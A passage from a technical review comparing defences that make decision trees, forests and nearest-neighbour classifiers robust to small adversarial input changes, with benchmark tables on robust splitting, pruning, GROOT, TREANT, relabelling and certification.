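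| Tree | Ionosphere | 0.929 → 0.986 | 0.096 → 0.358 |
| Forest | Breast cancer | 0.993 → 0.993 | 0.244 → 0.396 |
| Forest | Diabetes | 0.760 → 0.753 | 0.072 → 0.154 |
| Forest | Digits 2 vs 6 | 0.983 → 0.986 | 0.121 → 0.341 |

Attack distance rose in every case, and only the diabetes tree lost much clean accuracy. About 65% of the people in the diabetes data belong to the larger class, so a tree with 68.8% accuracy is barely better than one that always predicts that class. The ionosphere improvement is small, at four more correct answers out of 70. Chen and colleagues suggest that robust splitting can help clean accuracy because it favours thresholds with few samples nearby, which random noise is also less likely to affect.

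In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, robust splitting had a median score of 2.33 on single trees but only 1.12 on forests. The forests in the table above did much better. On diabetes, for example, the distance more than doubled, compared with a score of 1.25 in the benchmark. The two sets of forests had different settings, so the comparison is loose, but it adds to the suspicion that the benchmark's approximate attack understates the gains in forests.

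### Removing samples that conflict

Adversarial pruning leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and deletes the fewest training samples needed to put different classes more than 2r apart, where r is the radius to defend. Yang and colleagues represent the samples as points in a graph and draw a line between any two from different classes that are no more than 2r apart. They then delete the smallest set of points that touches every line, known as a minimum vertex cover.

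With two classes, this is quick to solve. Every line runs from one class to the other, so the smallest set of samples to remove can be derived from the largest set of lines that share no endpoints, which a standard algorithm finds. With three or more classes the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many samples as necessary. It still separates the classes, so the extra removals reduce the training data but not the robustness.

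On the seven points with r = 0.10, pruning deletes only the sample at 0.35, which conflicts with the samples at 0.20 and 0.30. The remaining six samples are symmetric around 0.50, and a tree, a forest and a 1-NN model trained on them each switch class at that point. Each model scores 6/7 on clean and robust accuracy, the most that the class separation allows. Retraining achieved this reliably only for the one-split tree.

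For 1-NN, pruning resembles the trimming method of Wang and colleagues, which also keeps samples whose neighbours share a class. Pruning matched trimming on four of the nine data sets and scored higher on the other five.

### Gains and costs of pruning

Yang and colleagues pruned with r = 0.3. The next table gives each robustness score, followed in brackets by the drop in clean accuracy in percentage points, calculated from their accuracy figures. A negative drop means accuracy improved. The test sets have 200 samples, so one sample changes accuracy by half a point.

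| Data set | 1-NN | 3-NN | Tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 1.65 (−1.5) | 1.20 (−1.0) | 2.37 (2.0) | 1.04 (0.5) |
| Breast cancer | 1.41 (0) | 1.39 (1.5) | 1.19 (−3.5) | 1.26 (0.5) |
| Forest cover type | 4.38 (4.0) | 3.31 (6.5) | 4.51 (3.5) | 2.13 (7.0) |
| Diabetes | 4.69 (3.5) | 2.97 (10.0) | 2.22 (4.5) | 2.22 (9.5) |
| T-shirts vs shirts | 2.59 (3.5) | 1.75 (4.5) | 2.57 (3.5) | 1.77 (3.5) |
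| Dresses vs sandals | 1.19 (2.0) | 1.15 (1.5) | 2.06 (5.5) | 1.41 (7.5) |
| Fourclass | 3.09 (25.0) | 3.09 (24.5) | 3.04 (22.0) | 3.59 (31.5) |
| Half-moons | 2.78 (8.0) | 1.92 (9.5) | 2.58 (28.0) | 1.82 (17.5) |
| Digits 1 vs 7 | 1.39 (1.0) | 1.13 (2.5) | 1.32 (2.0) | 1.26 (2.5) |
| Median score (mean cost) | 2.59 (5.1) | 1.75 (6.6) | 2.37 (7.5) | 1.77 (8.9) |

The median scores for retraining on the same data were 0.83, 0.88, 1.11 and 1.03. Pruning is clearly the stronger defence by this measure, especially for 1-NN, but it sometimes reduces clean accuracy severely. On Fourclass, clean accuracy fell from 1.000 to 0.750 for 1-NN and from 0.980 to 0.665 for the forest.

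The diabetes scores make the method look better than it is. The pruned 1-NN and the pruned forest both had a clean accuracy of 66.0%, the same as a 3-NN model that predicted one class for every one of the same test samples. Roughly 370 of the 568 training samples belonged to the larger class, and pruning kept only 379 samples, so it had removed nearly all of the smaller class. A model that nearly always predicts the same class is hard to fool, so its score of 4.69 is little evidence that it can still detect diabetes.

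The radius controls this trade-off. With r = 0.1, 1-NN lost an average of only 0.6 points of clean accuracy, but its median score was just 1.07. On half-moons, however, it scored 2.60 and lost half a point. With r = 0.5, pruning left T-shirts, Fourclass and half-moons so one-sided that every model's accuracy fell to between 48.0% and 56.5%.

Pruning with a small radius may also fail to make trees more robust. *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) compared ordinary trees with trees trained on pruned data, using ten data sets and perturbation budgets from 0.005 to 0.1. On six data sets, both had the same robust accuracy to three decimal places. Pruning removes conflicts between samples but does not control where the tree splits. Two samples can be far apart on one feature while the tree separates them on another, where their values almost match. This cannot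 happen with a single feature, as in the seven-point example.

### Faster and more realistic robust splitting

Vos and Verwer developed GROOT, a faster form of robust splitting. They proved that Gini impurity is highest when the same share of each class falls on the left of the split, so a formula, rather than a search, gives the number of samples a worst-case attacker would move. GROOT also tries thresholds at a distance ε on either side of each sample, where the sample enters or leaves the attacker's reach. The user can set a separate attack budget for each feature and choose whether both classes attack or only the malicious one.

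The GROOT experiments used trees of depth 4 on 14 data sets and attacked them optimally with a budget of 0.1. Averaged over the published results, robust accuracy was 0.77 for GROOT and 0.56 for ordinary trees. On sonar recordings, it was 0.43 for GROOT and 0.05 for ordinary trees. On two of the data sets, ordinary trees were as robust as GROOT's.

TREANT, by Calzavara and colleagues, did almost as well on average in that comparison, at 0.77, but took about a hundred times as long to train. It grows a tree to minimise the loss after an attacker has replaced every training sample with its most damaging permitted version. When a tree is grown one split at a time, a split may look safe when the algorithm chooses it, but an attacker who sees the finished tree can exploit splits further down. To prevent this, TREANT passes constraints down the tree and rejects later splits that would undo the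 protection of earlier ones. Calzavara and colleagues report that, against the strongest attacker in their tests, its AUC was roughly 10% to 20% higher than that of earlier defences.

Giving every feature the same perturbation budget suits images better than fraud or spam detection, where some changes are much harder for an attacker to make than others. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* sets budgets by feature and by direction of change. Its training algorithm assigns each sample that could cross a threshold to whichever side makes the split worse.

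With equal budgets, this algorithm raised the average attack distance for a forest on the digits 2 and 6 from 0.041 to 0.266 and left clean accuracy at 99.35%. On engine-misfire data, the distance rose from 0.028 to 0.111, but accuracy fell from 97.92% to 92.26%. That is close to the 90.5% a model would get by always predicting the larger class, and the forest rarely predicted the smaller class.

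Unequal budgets for changes to different features helped boosted trees that detect spam links on Twitter. Spammers can easily add redirects to a link, but cutting the number of sites that share a server means renting more servers. Defending against changes that nobody could afford lowers clean accuracy without any benefit. The best model made evasion 10.6 times as costly, while accuracy fell from 99.38% to 96.54% and false alarms rose from 0.89% to 4.09%. Another cost-aware model was more accurate than one trained by the method of Chen and colleagues (97.82% against 96.59%), raised about half as many false alarms, and cost more to evade under all four ways of pricing the changes.

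### Relabelling a finished tree

Vos and Verwer also propose a method for making existing trees more robust, which keeps every threshold and changes only the classes in the leaves. It connects two training samples of different classes in a graph if an attacker could move both into the same leaf, since no label for that leaf would be right for both. The method then ignores a minimum vertex cover, the smallest set of samples whose removal leaves no connected pairs, and uses the rest to label the leaves.

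On the seven points, relabelling repairs the fully grown tree that retraining damaged. Once the method ignores the sample at 0.35, attacked class 0 samples can reach every leaf below the tree's last cut, at 0.55, so the method labels all those leaves class 0. This leaves 0.55 as the only decision boundary and raises robust accuracy from 4/7 to 6/7. Relabelling does not help the original tree, because it cannot move that tree's only threshold, at 0.325.

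On their ten data sets, relabelling ordinary trees of depth 5 raised average robust accuracy from 0.63 to 0.75 and lowered clean accuracy from 0.85 to 0.82. For forests, both changes were larger: robust accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.76 and clean accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.81. Part of the forests' gain again comes from predicting the same class for every input. On data about which chemicals biodegrade, a forest's robust accuracy rose from 0.173 to 0.663 while its clean accuracy fell from 0.868 to 0.663, which matches the 66% of samples that belong to the larger class.

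### Choosing the budget and certifying the result

The clean-accuracy losses in the pruning table were measured with a budget of 0.3. Gerlach and colleagues used much smaller budgets, from 0.00015 to 0.06. They chose budgets at which attacks fool an ordinary forest on about a tenth of samples, a low target they set partly because small changes are harder to detect. They could search for the budget 10 to more than 1,000 times faster by using a forest with a tenth as many trees, provided the trees were nearly as deep as in the final model.

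They then tuned each defence for both clean and adversarial accuracy, and tuned the training budget too instead of fixing it at the attack budget. The table gives median clean accuracy, then adversarial accuracy.

| Data set | Ordinary forest | Robust-splitting forest | GROOT forest | Robust boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 0.77 / 0.10 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.78 |
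| Malware prediction | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| Ionosphere | 0.92 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| German credit | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.72 |
| Wine | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.94 / 0.83 |
| Adult income | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.85 |

At these budgets, neither robust forest lost more than 3 points of clean accuracy, and both were slightly more accurate than the ordinary forest on the malware and ionosphere data. The paper's definition of adversarial accuracy includes wrong predictions, but the published figures never exceed clean accuracy, so the researchers probably counted only correct predictions, as in robust accuracy.

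The fraud result is the most striking, but it also calls for the most caution. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that ordinary boosted trees gained robustness on this data by mostly predicting the larger class. They do not report detection rates, so the robust forests' 73% and 76% could also come partly from predicting the larger class.

The boosted trees trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's robust method were as robust overall as the GROOT forests, but took 2,823 seconds to train on the fraud data, compared with 2.5 seconds for GROOT. TREANT took 2,905 seconds on the 351 ionosphere samples and exceeded the time limit on the three largest data sets.

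Certification means proving that no change within the budget can flip a prediction. The exact region-based attack does this for single trees and 1-NN. Forests need a solver, whose running time grows steeply with the depth and number of trees. Gerlach and colleagues found that GROOT and robust-splitting forests took 10 to 100 times as long to certify as to train. Boosted trees were generally about ten times faster to certify than forests. Tuning involves certifying every candidate model, so they checked only a small sample of the data during tuning. A faster heuristic gave inconsistent results in their early tests, so they kept the exact method.

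### When plain retraining is still reasonable

Retraining makes most sense when the defender knows the attack and the attacker cannot adapt it. If sensors drift by a known amount, or an old spam tool always alters messages in the same way, adding altered copies to the training set trains the model on the cases it will receive. Replaying the attack is then a fair test, as long as the training data contains no copies of test records.

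Some attacks also follow rules that are hard to express as a budget for each feature. Padding a network packet, for example, changes several length features together, but robust splitting would treat these changes as independent. Retraining can use any attack that produces valid samples, including one that edits the packets themselves. The defender should still run new attacks on the retrained model under the same rules.

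One practical reason to retrain is that it needs only the library's ordinary fitting function, whereas robust splitting needs a modified one. For the cost-aware forests, the method by Chen and colleagues had to be rewritten for scikit-learn because it existed only for XGBoost. This argument does not apply to pruning the training set, which also works with any library and is the better choice for k-NN unless the attack is fixed and known.

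Retrained trees should be shallow so that they don't memorise the added samples, but limiting depth alone is not a defence. Chen and colleagues trained ordinary boosted trees of several depths on handwritten digits, and even the shallowest were much easier to fool than trees grown with robust splitting.
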